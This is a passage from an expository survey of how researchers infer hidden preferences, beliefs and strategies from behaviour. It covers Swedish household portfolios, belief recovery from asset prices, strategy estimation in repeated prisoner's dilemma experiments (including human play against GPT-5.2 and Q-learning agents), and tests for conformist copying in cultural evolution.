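of its wealth each year, where δ is its rate of impatience and ψ is its willingness to shift consumption between years when returns change. If r is 2%, the last bracket equals 3.5%. A household that consumes 4% of its wealth could then have ψ = 0.5 and δ = 4.5%, or ψ = 0.25 and δ = 5.5%. If r rises by one percentage point, the first household increases this share by half a point and the second by three quarters. So the portfolio identifies risk aversion, but separating patience from ψ also takes evidence of how saving responds to changing conditions.

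In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, Calvet, Campbell, Gomes and Sodini use a more realistic life-cycle model to estimate all three parameters from Swedish households' wealth and portfolios over several years. They find modest differences in risk aversion and large differences in patience. This supports including patience among the explanations of wealth, although the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about the investment returns households expect.

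### Recovering beliefs from prices

Investors may also hold different portfolios because they disagree about the future. Hugonnier and Nik Nejad (2025) prove in *Heterogeneous Beliefs Recovery* that, under strong assumptions, an observer can use the movements of one risky asset's price and the interest rate to infer how wealth is divided among investors with different beliefs.

In their model, each investor has a fixed belief about how fast the economy's total consumption will grow. When consumption rises unexpectedly, optimists gain wealth at the expense of pessimists, and prices respond. Suppose half of all consumption comes from investors who expect 1% growth and half from investors who expect 3%. If utility is logarithmic and consumption has a volatility of 2% a year, a sudden 1% rise in consumption lifts the consumption-weighted average belief from 2% to about 2.25%. If everyone had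 expected 2%, the average would not have moved. We can therefore infer how much investors disagree from the size of the shift.

The full proof repeats this step. Let mₙ be the nth moment of beliefs, weighted by each investor's share of consumption. Prices and interest rates directly reveal m₁ and m₂. The rate at which mₙ moves together with growth in total consumption is

(mₙ₊₁ − m₁mₙ)/γ

where γ is the investors' common risk aversion. Watching how m₂ moves therefore reveals m₃, watching m₃ reveals m₄, and so on. Because beliefs lie within a bounded range, the complete list of moments determines their distribution. Watching agents for a few rounds revealed only the first few moments of their cooperation probabilities, but an observer who sees prices continuously can in principle recover all of them in an arbitrarily short time.

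The result requires all investors to have the same constant relative risk aversion and the same patience, and the observer must know the model's structure. With constant absolute risk aversion instead, the distribution of consumption across beliefs stays fixed, and the method can't recover moments beyond the second. If risk aversion varied across investors, their beliefs would also be harder to infer, because a less risk-averse investor gains from good news in much the same way as an optimist.

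No one observes prices continuously, and small errors would build up quickly over repeated steps. Hugonnier and Nik Nejad therefore propose searching for the distribution of beliefs that best reproduces a series of separate observations. On simulated data, this method correctly found the number of investor types and their beliefs. They also extend the theorem to several assets and to some models in which investors learn.

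Even with perfect data, we can infer from prices only how much wealth backs each belief, not how many people hold it. A few rich optimists can have the same effect on the market as many poorer ones.

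## Estimating which strategies people play in repeated games

Researchers who study repeated games can sometimes check an estimated mix of strategies against the truth, which is rarely possible in research on wealth. They can do this because they can watch people play in a laboratory and also ask them to write down their strategies. Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma.

In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 32 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator 12. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated version, each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ, so a player who defects now may earn less in later rounds as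 a result. A match is the full series of rounds between the same two players.

Most of the strategies that researchers consider depend only on the previous round:

| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other player defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
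| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Semi-Grim | Varies | Usually cooperate | Sometimes cooperate | Sometimes cooperate | Usually defect |

Tit-for-Tat players copy the other player's last move. Grim players cooperate until someone defects, then always defect. Semi-Grim players randomise after a round in which exactly one player defected, cooperating with the same probability whichever player it was.

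### Strategies that look the same

Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim all cooperate as long as the other player does. If a population contains only these three strategies and nobody makes mistakes, everyone cooperates in every round, and any mix of the three fits the data however long the observer watches. Their shares can be identified only if the data include histories after which the strategies prescribe different actions.

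An opponent who always defects distinguishes Always Cooperate from Tit-for-Tat and Grim, but doesn't separate the last two, because players of both cooperate once and then defect for good. To separate them, the opponent must defect and then cooperate. A Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, copying the other player's first move. In the third round, a Tit-for-Tat player cooperates and a Grim player defects. If δ is one half, only a quarter of matches last that long.

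How much an observer can learn about one player's strategy therefore depends on the other players' strategies. A Grim player is easy to recognise when some of the population plays Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, but impossible to recognise when everybody cooperates.

### The strategy frequency estimation method

The usual way to estimate the mix is strategy frequency estimation, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It is a mixture model in which the analyst supplies a set of candidate strategies and assumes that each subject follows one of them throughout.

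For each subject and each candidate, the analyst goes through the rounds in order. Given what both players have done so far in the match, the candidate prescribes an action, and the analyst checks whether the subject took it. People slip, so the model lets a subject take the wrong action with probability ε in any round, independently of other rounds. If subject i took the action that strategy k prescribes in a rounds and the opposite action in d rounds, the probability of that subject's choices under strategy k is

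Pᵢₖ = (1 − ε)ᵃ εᵈ

The analyst doesn't know which strategy the subject follows, and so averages these probabilities over the candidates, weighting each by its share πₖ. Taking the logarithm of this average for every subject and adding up gives the log-likelihood:

L = Σᵢ log(Σₖ πₖPᵢₖ)

A computer then searches for the shares and the error rate that make L as large as possible.

Suppose a subject cooperates twice, defects, then cooperates, while the opponent cooperates, defects and cooperates in the first three rounds. Tit-for-Tat prescribes all four of the subject's choices. Grim and Always Cooperate each differ from them in one round, and Always Defect differs in three. With ε = 0.1, the probability of the subject's choices is 0.656 under Tit-for-Tat, 0.073 under Grim or Always Cooperate, and 0.0009 under Always Defect. If the four strategies were equally common, the chance that this subject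 plays Tit-for-Tat would be 82%. If both players had cooperated in every round, the subject's choices would have had the same probability, 0.656, under Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Cooperate.

The formula also shows how identification fails. If Tit-for-Tat and Grim fit every subject's choices equally well, L depends only on the sum of their shares, so any split of that sum between them gives the same L.

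Players react to each other, which would normally violate the independence that mixture models need. The method avoids this problem because the action each strategy prescribes already depends on the earlier rounds, but the errors must still be independent. The error rate can also hide misspecification, since the model counts any behaviour that fits none of the candidate strategies as a mistake.

### Comparing the estimates with written strategies

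Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the method by getting subjects to reveal their strategies. In their main design, 246 subjects first played normally for about 20 minutes. They then wrote a plan for what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. For another 20 minutes they kept choosing for themselves, and between matches they could see what their plan would have done and revise it. After that, the plan determined all their choices for about 15 matches, so a careless plan would cost them money.

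The experimenters could then estimate the mix from the subjects' round-by-round choices and compare it with the plans. The table gives two treatments, using only data in which the subject's plan was one of the candidates:

| | Plans, δ = 9/10, reward 32 | Estimate | Plans, δ = 3/4, reward 48 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2% | 9% | 9% | 17% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 50% | 50% | 36% | 13% |
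| Grim | 22% | 11% | 41% | 56% |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | 7% | 7% | None | None |
| Always Defect | 18% | 23% | 14% | 15% |

The estimates are fairly good when δ is 9/10. When δ is 3/4 and joint cooperation pays 48 points, the estimated share of Tit-for-Tat is far too low, but the three cooperative strategies together make up 86% of both the plans and the estimate. Their combined share is therefore correct but wrongly divided among them, as one would expect if few rounds could distinguish them. When subjects had plans but still made their own choices, they cooperated in 77% of rounds in this treatment, compared with 53% in the other.

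A shortage of informative rounds probably explains only part of the error. Dal Bó and Fréchette also simulated 1,000 experiments of the same size for each treatment, with subjects who kept to one strategy and made independent errors. In the treatment with the bad estimate, the simulated estimates of Tit-for-Tat had a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, while the real estimate was off by 23. Real subjects may have changed strategy between matches, or played differently from how they planned.

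Leaving a strategy off the list causes a different error. When δ was 3/4 and joint cooperation earned 32 points, 47% of plans were Always Defect. With the candidate set from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 study, which lacks Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, the estimated share was 74%. A Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player whose opponents keep defecting never cooperates, so the method counted many such players as Always Defect. When Dal Bó and Fréchette added the missing strategy, the estimate fell to 48%.

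The new estimate is less accurate than it looks, because it puts Suspicious Tit-for-Tat at 29% when only 10% of plans were of this kind. About a fifth of the plans matched none of the candidates on either list. Some of these unlisted plans produce the same behavior as Always Defect. For example, 9% of subjects ended with a plan to defect at first and cooperate only after both players had cooperated. Someone who follows this plan without mistakes never cooperates, because their own defection rules out mutual cooperation. The share of people who would always have defected in practice was therefore higher than 47%, so part of the apparent overestimate was correct.

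Dal Bó and Fréchette simulated 6,000 data sets from populations in which most players used strategies that depend on more than the previous round. The method recovered the combined share of these strategies reasonably well, and the estimated share was never as low as in the real data. Their conclusion that most people use simple strategies is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the method, as long as any more complex strategies people might use resemble the simulated ones.

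### Tit-for-Tat or Semi-Grim?

Estimates can differ even more when the candidate set includes strategies that randomise. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) analysed one treatment from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment and estimated that 55% of subjects played Tit-for-Tat. Breitmoser (2015) analysed the same treatment and estimated that 90% played Semi-Grim, as Romero and Rosokha (2023) report in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

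As with the coin-tossers earlier, people who randomise after a lopsided round can look like a mix of people who always cooperate then and people who never do. Following the same people helps less here, because lopsided rounds are uncommon and there are only a few observations of each person. To show how easily short records can mislead an analyst, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, simulated 100 people who each toss a fair coin four times, and grouped them by how often they got heads. The grouping always produced at least three "types", with heads about 15%, 50% and 85% of the time.

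Backhaus and Breitmoser argue for Semi-Grim using 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. In each experiment, the average cooperation rate is fairly close to 90% after both players cooperated, 30% after only one did and 10% after neither did. They fixed these three rates in advance and assumed a population of defectors and two kinds of Semi-Grim players, one cooperating in the first round 90% of the time and the other 30%. This model fitted inexperienced subjects significantly better than the best combination of pure (non-random) strategies they could find, and fitted experienced subjects slightly better. The comparison uses each subject's record, so it is evidence about individuals as well as averages.

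They also found that the shares of their three types change systematically with δ. Estimated shares of pure strategies tend to vary between treatments without an obvious pattern, which suggests a problem with the candidate set.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's evidence suggests that subjects play pure strategies. Depending on the treatment, 75% to 95% of subjects' records in matches of more than one round agreed in every round with Always Defect, Grim or Tit-for-Tat. Agreement was much lower in populations simulated with more complicated strategies. Some sessions also offered a menu that included cooperating at random with a fixed probability, but none of the 162 subjects in these sessions made this their final choice.

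This evidence is weaker against Semi-Grim than it first appears. The random option on the menu ignored what the other player did, so people could reject it and still randomise after lopsided rounds. The strategies in the simulated populations had longer memories but did not randomise. And a Semi-Grim player who cooperates 30% of the time after a lopsided round defects the other 70%, so after an opponent's first defection they usually make the same choice as a Tit-for-Tat or Grim player.

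Romero and Rosokha let 124 subjects build randomised strategies directly by setting a probability of cooperating, from 0 to 100%, for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous round. This allowed about 10 billion strategies. Subjects played 60 matches with δ = 0.95, and their strategies determined their choices in the last 40.

In the final 20 matches, 67% of subjects used a strategy that randomised in at least one situation. Almost all the others used exactly Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect. Yet in 69% of these matches, a subject's choices exactly matched what one of five pure strategies would have produced. Choices can therefore often match a pure strategy exactly even when most people randomise, at least a little.

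None of the 124 subjects had built Semi-Grim. When Romero and Rosokha allowed deviations of up to 25 percentage points, only 10 subjects' strategies counted as Semi-Grim. The most common kind of randomised strategy was closer to Tit-for-Tat. A typical example cooperates 60% of the time after a round in which only the player using it defected, but 25% of the time after a round in which only the other player defected.

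Romero and Rosokha then estimated the mix from the subjects' choices alone, using Breitmoser's six candidates, and got a 35% share for Semi-Grim. They attribute this mistake to two features of the model. It ignores the first round, so it can group people who start by cooperating with people who start by defecting. Semi-Grim also prescribes what nearly everyone does after joint cooperation and joint defection, which preceded about 80% of choices. Its one free probability can then adjust to fit the few remaining choices, which followed rounds in which only one player cooperated. Some of the people classified as Semi-Grim played almost exactly Grim, Tit-for-Tat or Always Defect.

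Using 20 pure strategies as the candidates led to the opposite mistake. The method correctly found that Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Defect were the most common, but it counted their randomised versions as pure, so the estimates alone would not have shown that most subjects randomised.

Backhaus and Breitmoser object that the strategies people write down may differ from what they do when they choose round by round. Subjects may prefer simple plans because it is easier to work out what a simple plan will earn. A plan also stays in force for many matches, which spreads the risk and changes the incentives. Backhaus and Breitmoser think nobody can currently measure the resulting bias.

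Romero and Rosokha's own data partly support this objection. When subjects chose by hand, they cooperated 35% of the time after a round in which only the other player had defected. In the last 20 matches, when the strategies they had built determined their choices, the rate was 12%. Semi-Grim differs from Tit-for-Tat and Grim in this situation, so subjects who never built Semi-Grim may still have played something closer to it by hand. Romero and Rosokha suggest that incentives, time to think and learning may all have contributed to the drop. Dal Bó and Fréchette found few significant effects of asking subjects for plans, but their estimates for rounds in which only one player defected were imprecise.

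The experiment shows that a large estimated share of Semi-Grim can arise when nobody plays it, but not that this happened in the 12 experiments that Backhaus and Breitmoser analysed. Settling that would take many more lopsided rounds per person, which researchers could get by using computer opponents that cooperate at random half the time. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's simulations, such opponents made it possible to recover even a single subject's strategy. Real people might play differently, though, if they noticed that their opponent wasn't responding to them.

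### Playing against AI

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) use the same method in *Playing Against the Machine* to compare how people play against humans and against machines. They had 234 people play seven matches each, either against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or against another person. Some could chat with their opponent before each match or each round, and others could not chat.

Their candidate set had six strategies. Besides Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, it included win-stay, lose-shift, whose followers cooperate if both players did the same thing in the previous round, and a strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds. Estimates for the human players in three of the treatments were:

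| | AI opponent, no chat | AI opponent, chat every round | Human opponent, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40% | 6% | 5% |
| Always Cooperate | 6% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim | 40% | 12% | 28% |
| Other two strategies | 5% | 42% | 12% |
| Rounds that follow a defection in the same match | 46.5% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can chat tend to reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. They also warn that the figures in the last row limit what the estimates can show. Every candidate strategy except Always Defect prescribes cooperation until someone defects, so when people played the AI with chat in every round, only 16% of rounds could help to separate the other five.

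Those five strategies have a combined share of about 95% against both human and AI opponents, so the difference between the two treatments depends entirely on how the method divides this share. The gap in Tit-for-Tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), while the gap in Always Cooperate is not quite significant (p = 0.06). The claim that Tit-for-Tat was rarer against the AI is safer than the claim that most people cooperated unconditionally, since 42% of people who chatted with the AI fall under two other conditional strategies.

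Earlier researchers had used 24 candidate strategies for a similar experiment, but Anwar and Georgalos chose six, partly because a longer list risks overfitting short matches. They also tried adding Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, but the list they reported, which fitted best, leaves it out. This omission probably matters less here than in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of matches, so a Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player would normally have cooperated in the second round and been easy to distinguish from Always Defect.

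The estimates for the AI are also hard to interpret. Tit-for-Tat's estimated share is 90% without chat, 64% with chat every round, and 47% with chat before each match, where Grim's is 43%. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this variation to differences in how the human players behaved, and note that GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation in every treatment. But Tit-for-Tat and Grim both open with cooperation, so we can't tell from the first move whether chatting changed the AI's strategy.

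When the players are learning algorithms, the main risk is that a list of strategies designed for people leaves out some that the algorithms use. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied Q-learning, in which a program estimates how valuable each action is in each situation and updates its estimates from experience. When the same two programs always played each other, they often used Tit-for-Tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but hardly ever Grim. Some used a previously undocumented strategy, win-shift, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round.

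Two players using win-shift, lose-shift alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. An observer who saw only that they cooperate half the time could confuse them with two players who toss coins. An analyst whose list of candidate strategies lacked win-shift, lose-shift would have to assign them to another strategy. The results also depend on how the programs learn. When Kasberger and colleagues matched programs with changing partners in larger groups, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and Grim became common.

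Researchers can identify strategies more easily in simple algorithms than in people. A program that remembers one round and doesn't randomise has only 16 possible rules for responding to the four possible outcomes. A researcher can list all of them, or look up the program's estimated values to see which action it would take after each outcome.

### How far ahead people reason

Even if we know a person's strategy, we may not know why they chose it. In level-k models, people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about others. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players.

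Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, apply this idea to whole strategies. Their 394 subjects chose one of ten strategies at the start of each match. In the first and last matches, they also reported which strategies they expected others to choose. Gill and Rosokha needed these beliefs because choices alone can't identify a person's level. One subject may choose Always Defect because they think the opponent is equally likely to choose any strategy, which is a level-1 belief, while another may choose it because they expect the opponent to choose Always Defect, which is a level-2 belief if level-1 players would choose that strategy.

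Gill and Rosokha classify a subject as level 1 or level 2 only if both the strategy and the stated beliefs are close enough to the model's predictions. Subjects who fit neither level stay unclassified, whereas strategy frequency estimation assigns every subject to a candidate strategy. A substantial fraction of subjects fit one of the two levels. Those with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be level 2 than level 1, and subjects shifted towards level 2 with experience.

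These results depend on the list of strategies in a new way, because the model assumes that level-0 players choose uniformly from that list, which affects what a level-1 player should do. In the game with a reward of 32 points and δ = 9/10, if the list contains only Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, a level-1 player should choose Tit-for-Tat or Grim. Both earn an average of 29.2 points per round, compared with 26.7 for Always Defect. Adding Always Cooperate to the list raises these averages to 29.9 for Tit-for-Tat and Grim and 32.5 for Always Defect, so a level-1 player should choose Always Defect instead.

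In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, subjects chose from the same list of strategies that the model uses, so the assumption is more reasonable there than it would be for people who can play however they like. Gill and Rosokha set the tolerance for a "close enough" match at the value that assigned the most subjects to exactly one level. The number of subjects they classified is therefore not strong evidence for the model by itself, but they report that their findings hold for other tolerances.

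### Different payoffs or different equilibria

People with the same goals can behave differently because they expect different behaviour from others. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma above, two Grim players are in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect. If one group cooperates and another defects, they may therefore have different goals, or they may have the same goals but be in different equilibria.

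Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019) study this problem in *Identification of Games of Incomplete Information with Multiple Equilibria and Unobserved Heterogeneity*. They consider data from many separate markets where each player knows something about its own payoffs that the others don't. Hidden groups of markets may differ in their payoffs, the equilibrium their players have settled on, or both.

For example, imagine many towns with three shops each. In half the towns, each shop opens on any given Sunday with probability 0.07, and in the other half with probability 0.93. Suppose that a shop's log-odds of opening (the logarithm of the probability of opening divided by the probability of staying closed) are

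a + bq

where q is the average probability that the other two shops open. The number a measures how profitable Sunday trade is for a shop on its own, and b measures how much it gains when other shops attract customers to the town.

One explanation is that shops don't affect each other, so b = 0, and that a is −2.58 in the quiet towns and 2.58 in the busy ones. Another is that every town has a = −3 and b = 6, but shops expect each other to open with probability 0.07 in the quiet towns and 0.93 in the busy ones. Their log-odds of opening are then −3 + 6 × 0.07 = −2.58 in the quiet towns and −3 + 6 × 0.93 = 2.58 in the busy ones, which correspond to the probabilities they expected. Both explanations predict the same openings.

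To separate them, the analyst needs something that affects one player's payoff without directly affecting the others'. Suppose one shop's Sunday wages rise, so that it opens less often. The other two shops carry on as before if b = 0 but also open less often if b = 6, and the analyst can work out b from the size of their response. The analyst can then subtract bq from the log-odds in each group of towns to find a. The towns have the same payoffs and are in different equilibria if a is the same in both groups, while a difference in a means that their payoffs differ.

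Before doing this, the analyst has to find the hidden groups. If the shops' private information is independent, their decisions are independent given the town's group, so the three shops can serve as the three occasions in Kruskal's theorem. But the groups found this way have no labels, so the analyst has to match those found before the wage rise with those found after it. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that this is possible if the hidden difference between towns only adds a fixed amount to payoffs. The analyst also has to rule out that the wage rise moved some towns from one equilibrium to the other.

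The answer matters to a government that wants more shops to open on Sundays. If the towns differ only in their equilibrium, a temporary subsidy could make a quiet town permanently busy. But if shops don't affect each other and Sunday trade is less profitable in the quiet towns, those towns will go quiet again when the subsidy ends.

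## Inferring how people copy each other from the popularity of what they copy

People and animals often decide what to do by copying others. Baby names, pottery designs and ways of opening a feeder spread partly this way. Researchers in cultural evolution call the different names, designs or methods variants. Often nobody recorded who copied whom, so researchers know only how common each variant is. From these frequencies they try to infer whether individuals copy at random, follow the majority or prefer certain variants. Here the strategy is a copying rule, and the outcome distribution is the popularity of the variants.

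Researchers in this field usually call the difficulty equifinality, meaning that different processes lead to the same or nearly the same population pattern. Kandler and Crema (2019), in *Analysing Cultural Frequency Data*, describe a standard model in which each new item is a copy of a randomly chosen existing one, except when someone occasionally invents a new variant. In this model, variants become fashionable and disappear again by chance alone, so even random copying can look purposeful.

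### Conformist copying and its S-shaped curve

Conformist copying means adopting the majority variant with a probability higher than its frequency. If 60% of a flock opens a feeder from the left, a random copier does so with probability 60%, and a conformist does so with a higher probability. Adopting the majority variant is therefore not enough to show conformity, since random copiers usually adopt it too.

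One conformist rule is to watch three randomly chosen individuals and do what most of them do. If a fraction p of the population uses a variant, the probability of adopting it is then

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

This is 10% when p is 20%, 65% when p is 60% and 90% when p is 80%. Plotted against p, it forms an S that lies below the diagonal for rare variants and above it for common ones. (This is different from the S-shaped curve that often shows how a new technology spreads over time.)

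Biologists have used this curve as evidence of conformity in animals. In one experiment, Lucy Aplin and colleagues trained some great tits to open a puzzle box by sliding a door left or right, then watched the technique spread through wild sub-populations. Untrained birds copied the locally common technique more often than its frequency would predict.

### Two rules that imitate conformity

Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated ten copying rules to find out which ones produce the S-curve. Each run had 100 individuals who started at random with one of two variants and took turns to copy. It ended when everyone had the same variant, or after 100 rounds. After 1,000 runs of each rule, they plotted the probability of copying a variant against its frequency and compared an S-curve with a straight line, using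 a score that penalises extra parameters. The table shows six of the rules, with positive numbers where the S-curve fitted better:

| Copying rule | Advantage of the S-curve |
|---|---|
| Conformist, knows all frequencies | 154 |
| Conformist, follows the majority of three | 258 |
| Copies at random from five fixed demonstrators | 170 |
| Prefers one variant | 200 |
| Copies anyone at random | −394 |
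| Copies at random within a family of five | −243 |

The third and fourth rules involve no conformity, but their scores fall between those of the two conformist rules. The four rules not shown, which include copying only some of the time, also gave straight lines.

Copying from a few demonstrators produces an S-curve because a small group soon becomes unanimous by chance. Suppose four of the five demonstrators and 80% of the population use the left side, and the fifth demonstrator then switches to it. Everyone who copies a demonstrator now adopts the left side, although only about 80% of the population uses it.

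The S-curve from preferences has a different cause, which Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, traced to the way the simulation combined its runs. In their version of the model, an individual watches one other at random, always adopts its preferred variant when it sees it, and adopts the other variant with probability q. If everyone prefers left, the probability of using left afterwards is p + p(1 − p)(1 − q). If everyone prefers right, it is p − p(1 − p)(1 − q). With q = 0.2, this gives:

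| Frequency of left | Random copying | Majority of three | All prefer left | All prefer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 59% | 21% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 79% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 93% | 67% |

Neither preference alone gives an S-curve. But every run in the 2016 simulation started with the variants about equally common, and the preferred one then spread. So almost all the data with left below one half came from runs in which everyone preferred right, and almost all the data with left above one half came from runs in which everyone preferred left. Pooling the runs gives 7%, 21%, 79% and 93%, which looks like strong conformity. When Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting frequencies, the S-curve disappeared.

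Preferences can also produce the same pattern as random copying. If half the population prefers one side and half the other, and these preferences are unrelated to what individuals currently do, the last two columns average exactly to the random-copying column.

Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, accepted this explanation but pointed out that real studies, including the one on great tits, also pool data. Different populations could also come to prefer different variants during an experiment. For example, if the first birds keep sliding a door to the left, it may start to slide more easily that way.

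Smaldino and colleagues also noted that the rule gives an S-curve only with at most 100 individuals and five demonstrators. They thought researchers would easily notice such influential individuals. Acerbi and colleagues replied that small groups with a few leaders are not unusual, and that many studies of conformity had not ruled out this explanation.

The critics were wrong on another point. Random copying can produce an S-curve if researchers measure a variant's frequency over a history of more than about 2,000 observations. The reply argued that the great-tit study exceeded this threshold because 367 birds had each seen about six solutions. Acerbi and colleagues withdrew the argument in a 2019 *Author Correction* because the relevant number was the six solutions each bird had seen.

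An S-curve is much better evidence of conformity when it comes from a single population in which the same variant has been both rare and common, because a shared preference would keep that population's curve on one side of the diagonal. Researchers still need to check whether individuals mostly copy a few leaders.

### How far population measures narrow down the rule

Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, asked more broadly whether researchers could infer whom people copy from the popularity of the variants if they knew everything else about the population.

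Kandler and colleagues simulated populations of 25, 50 or 100 people in five age groups, with five possible variants of each cultural trait. Everyone inherited a parent's variant at birth. Depending on the rule, they kept it for life or could later copy people of their own age, older people or anyone. The researchers also varied how often people interacted, how often they introduced a different variant by mistake or invention, and whether they were biased towards common variants.

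They compared five measures: the frequencies of all the variants, the frequency of the most common one, the number of variants in use, a diversity index, and the average time a variant stayed the most common. For each measure, they used 30,000 runs to find the range of results each rule produces, then calculated how much the ranges for two rules overlap. They counted two rules as distinguishable if the overlap was below 20%.

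If both rules are equally plausible beforehand, the best possible guess is wrong half as often as the overlap. With an overlap of 84%, for example, it is wrong 42% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The table gives the overlaps for 50 people with frequent interaction and innovation:

| Rules compared | All frequencies | Diversity | Time as most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents only or same age | 63% | 84% | 0% |
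| Parents only or older people | 60% | 73% | 39% |
| Parents only or anyone | 61% | 73% | 0% |
| Anyone or same age | 69% | 96% | 48% |
| Anyone or older people | 39% | 57% | 0% |
| Same age or older people | 52% | 58% | 10% |

Neither snapshot measure in the table could reliably distinguish any pair of rules, but the length of time a variant stayed the most popular distinguished four of the six pairs. Popular variants change slowest when people copy only their parents, because a variant can then spread only through births, deaths and innovation. With less interaction and innovation, even this measure could not reliably distinguish any of the rules.

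Conformity was also hard to detect. With five variants in use, the strongest bias in the simulations raised the chance of copying a variant used by half the population from 50% to 54.5%. This rarely changed diversity noticeably. The bias more clearly affected how long a variant remained the most common, especially in larger populations where people copied others of any age. When people copied only those older than themselves, Kandler and colleagues could reliably detect the bias only at its strongest, in a population of 100 with a high rate of innovation.

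These results are an upper limit on what researchers can learn from such measures, because the simulated record showed the most common variant at every step, while historical records usually have gaps.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

Even when many copying rules fit the data, researchers can still exclude others. Kandler and Powell (2018) argue in *Generative inference for cultural evolution* that these exclusions may be the most instructive result when data are sparse.

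Approximate Bayesian computation is a common way to infer copying rules from popularity data. The analyst chooses a range of plausible rules, picks one at random, simulates a population that follows it, and measures how far the simulated frequencies are from the real ones. After repeating this many times, the analyst keeps only the closest simulations. The rules that produced them are the ones consistent with the data. The method is useful because the probability of the data under a given rule is usually too hard to calculate directly.

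The result is a range of rules rather than a single rule. Kandler and Crema treat the width of this range as an informal measure of equifinality. If it is almost as wide as the starting range, or prior, the data have ruled out very little. The choice of prior also affects the result.

To cover many rules at once, Kandler and Crema make the probability of copying a variant with frequency p proportional to

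p^(1−b)

Copying is random if b = 0. It is conformist if b is negative, and anti-conformist (biased towards rare variants) if b is positive. If three variants have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance of copying the most common one is about 62% when b = −0.1 and 58% when b = 0.1.

A single b for the whole population can hide a mix of strategies. Kandler and Crema simulated populations in which each individual had its own b, with an average of zero. Diversity was consistent with everyone copying at random when the standard deviation of b was 0.1, but not when it was 0.2.

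### Pottery in the Merzbach valley

In *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016) applied the method to 5,804 decorated pots made by early farmers in western Germany. The pots carried 36 kinds of motif and came from eight phases covering about 180 years. One earlier study of the same pots found more diversity than random copying would produce and inferred anti-conformity, while another found a good match with random copying.

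Crema and colleagues ran ten million simulations of each of three models and kept the 200 that best matched the data. The first model assumed that the copying rule and the rate of pottery production never changed. In the simulations they kept, 95% of the values of b lay between −0.005 and 0.102, so random copying remained possible. The second model let production vary, and the range became 0.015 to 0.134, which suggests that the potters were anti-conformist.

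But neither model could reproduce the data. When Crema and colleagues simulated new pottery with the surviving parameter values, many of the real frequencies fell outside the predicted ranges. Some motifs had become steadily more popular in the later phases. A constant anti-conformist bias can't explain this, because it favours a motif only while the motif is rare. Approximate Bayesian computation always keeps the closest simulations, even if none is close to the data, so without this check an analyst could easily mistake a misspecified model's output for a precise finding.

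The third model let the copying rule change between phases. It reproduced all but three of the observed frequencies and suggested a shift from anti-conformity to conformity, although the ranges for b were wide. Matching the frequencies was easier for this model because it started each phase from the observed frequencies at the end of the previous one, so its errors could not build up over the whole 180 years. Crema and colleagues acknowledge that potters may instead have liked some motifs better, but their model left out such preferences and so could not test this.

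The pots barely narrowed the starting ranges for the other unknowns, such as the rate of innovation and how far back potters looked for designs to copy.

Some researchers avoid this problem by fixing the other unknowns in advance. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* (2019), a study of how musicians reuse parts of earlier recordings, set the population at 729 artists and the innovation rate at 3.7%. It then estimated b from the 1,000 simulations, out of 100,000, that best matched the data. Fixing these values can narrow the range for b, but errors in them can distort it.

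### Missing variants and populations out of equilibrium

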